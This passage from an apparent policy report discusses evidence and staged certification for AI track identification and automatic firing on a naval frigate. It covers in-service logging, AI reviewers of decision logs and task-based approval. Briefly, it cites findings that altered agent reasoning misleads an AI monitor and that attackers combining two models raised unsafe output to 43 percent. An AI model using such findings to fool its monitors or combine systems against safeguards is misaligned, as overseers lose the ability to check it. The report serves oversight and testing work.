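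Richard and colleagues find the largest gap in supervision. They could not establish criteria for how much a supervisor must know, how much time an intervention needs, or how much one person can supervise, because doing so requires studies of people, which their review did not cover. They argue that until such criteria exist, promises of human oversight rely on an operator's presence rather than on evidence that she exercises oversight. Their review used only public documents, so it may have missed better work in classified programmes. They also inferred the problems from how agentic systems work instead of demonstrating them in military tests.

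The missing studies may take years. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, calls human control a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It places tests of override and abort functions with real operators in 2029 and 2030, and notes that only defence agencies have access to those operators.

### Evidence after the system enters service

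Ships in service produce more evidence than any trial can, if their systems record it. For each transfer, the log should include the track, the old and new tier, the reading that fired the trigger, the software version, whether IFF and the data links were working, what the operator did, and what the track turned out to be. The system should also log tracks that nearly fired a trigger, because the navy needs them to work out how many transfers it should have made but didn't.

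In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University likewise propose decision logs that others can audit and mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, but they offer no test data for either. Richard and colleagues add that systems should record when and why operators reject a recommendation. The reasons help to show whether approval rates are rising because the machine has improved or because operators are checking less.

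Nobody can read every entry, so a navy may want another AI system to review them. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised an AI reviewer's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Such a reviewer can help select entries for people to examine, but shouldn't certify the system.

Serious errors are too rare to reveal a change quickly. Suppose the normal rate of wrongful transfers is 1 in 1,000, and a fault triples it. If the navy investigates whenever a ship has four or more in 1,000 transfers, it will notice the fault only about 35 percent of the time. If it pools 5,000 transfers from several ships and investigates at 11 or more, it will notice the fault about 88 percent of the time, with a similarly low risk of a false alarm. Near misses, such as a label that the operator corrected within seconds, are more common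 than serious errors and so reveal a change sooner.

The Pentagon's manual requires programme managers to set their own criteria for further testing after a system enters service. It also requires testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. At least three kinds of change should trigger further testing of a switching threshold.

A new version of the model may make different mistakes from the old one, so the navy has to repeat its tests. It can rerun the recorded tracks overnight, but the takeover tests need people. It also has to test the whole system and not just the new part, because parts can be less safe together than alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two AI models each produced unsafe output in less than 3 percent of attacks, while an attacker who combined them succeeded in 43 percent. Frequent updates also limit the data on each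 version. If the supplier changes the model every month and the ships log 500 transfers a month, no version collects enough clean transfers to push the upper bound below 0.6 percent, unless the navy can argue that results from the old version still apply.

The threat or the location may change. A faster missile leaves less time to respond, so the ranges have to change even if the software stays the same. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly in Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different.

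A change in the crew is the easiest to overlook because nobody edits the software. If the navy shortens its training or cuts a watch from three people to two, the old decision and orientation times no longer apply. They could also stop applying to the same crew after six months of letting the machine identify airliners.

Agentic systems can also change without an update, because their memory grows. At a change of watch, such a system may pass on its own guesses along with sensor data, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. To detect gradual changes, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the version that testers approved, giving it and the system in use the same sample of live inputs, and comparing the results.

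### When there is no time for full testing

One objection is that a country at war can't wait for 3,000 clean transfers. According to ARI, the US defense secretary has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed", arguing that moving slowly is worse than moving before every safety question is settled. The objection has some force, because a trigger protects nobody while it is still in trials, and an enemy may change its missiles before the trials end. But urgent use can also make people confident in a system without evidence, as it did with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991.

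A navy can act quickly on limited evidence if it restricts what the machine may do. After 300 transfers with no wrongful ones, the upper bound on the rate of wrongful transfers is 1 percent. If the permission is so narrow that the machine makes only five transfers a week, that bound allows an average of one wrongful transfer every 20 weeks, compared with five every week if the machine makes 500. The guidebook recommends a similar approach, called "task-based certification", in which testers certify the tasks that a system has shown it can do, withhold certification for the rest, and add more tasks as the system matures.

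For the frigate, the stages might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| What the machine may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| Record what it would have done | Basic software tests |
| Identify airliners on civil routes at the veto tier | 300 clean transfers in shadow mode |
| Identify all tracks at the veto tier | 3,000 clean transfers, and takeover tests with the ship's own crew |
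| Fire at objects faster than 600 m/s and lower than 50 m, in one sector, for four hours | 30,000 harmless tracks in shadow mode without one matching the firing rule, and simulated raids with decoys |

The first stage can begin at once, adds almost nothing to the crew's work, and goes faster in wartime because there are more tracks. The Pentagon also has separate test guidance for urgent acquisitions, which CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, lists alongside the guidance for ordinary programmes. CNAS suggests that the Pentagon could save time by adapting its safety rules for tests of uncrewed systems, since a failed test puts fewer people at risk when there is no crew on board.

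A weakness of staged approval is that stages tend to become permanent. ARI points out that programmes acquire supporters and forces come to depend on their equipment, so limits are harder to impose later. It instead proposes certification before the contract, with a document that lists the system's known failures and suitable uses. A navy that relies on stages should at least decide in advance which results would end a permission, name the person who must end it, and give it an expiry date. If nobody renews the permission, the task returns to the approval tier.

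The evidence from one stage also covers only the conditions in which the ships gathered it. Three thousand clean transfers in the open ocean are a poor basis for automatic identification in a strait, where airliners climb and descend near the ship and small boats clutter the radar. When the frigate enters the strait, the machine should return to shadow mode until it has built a record there.
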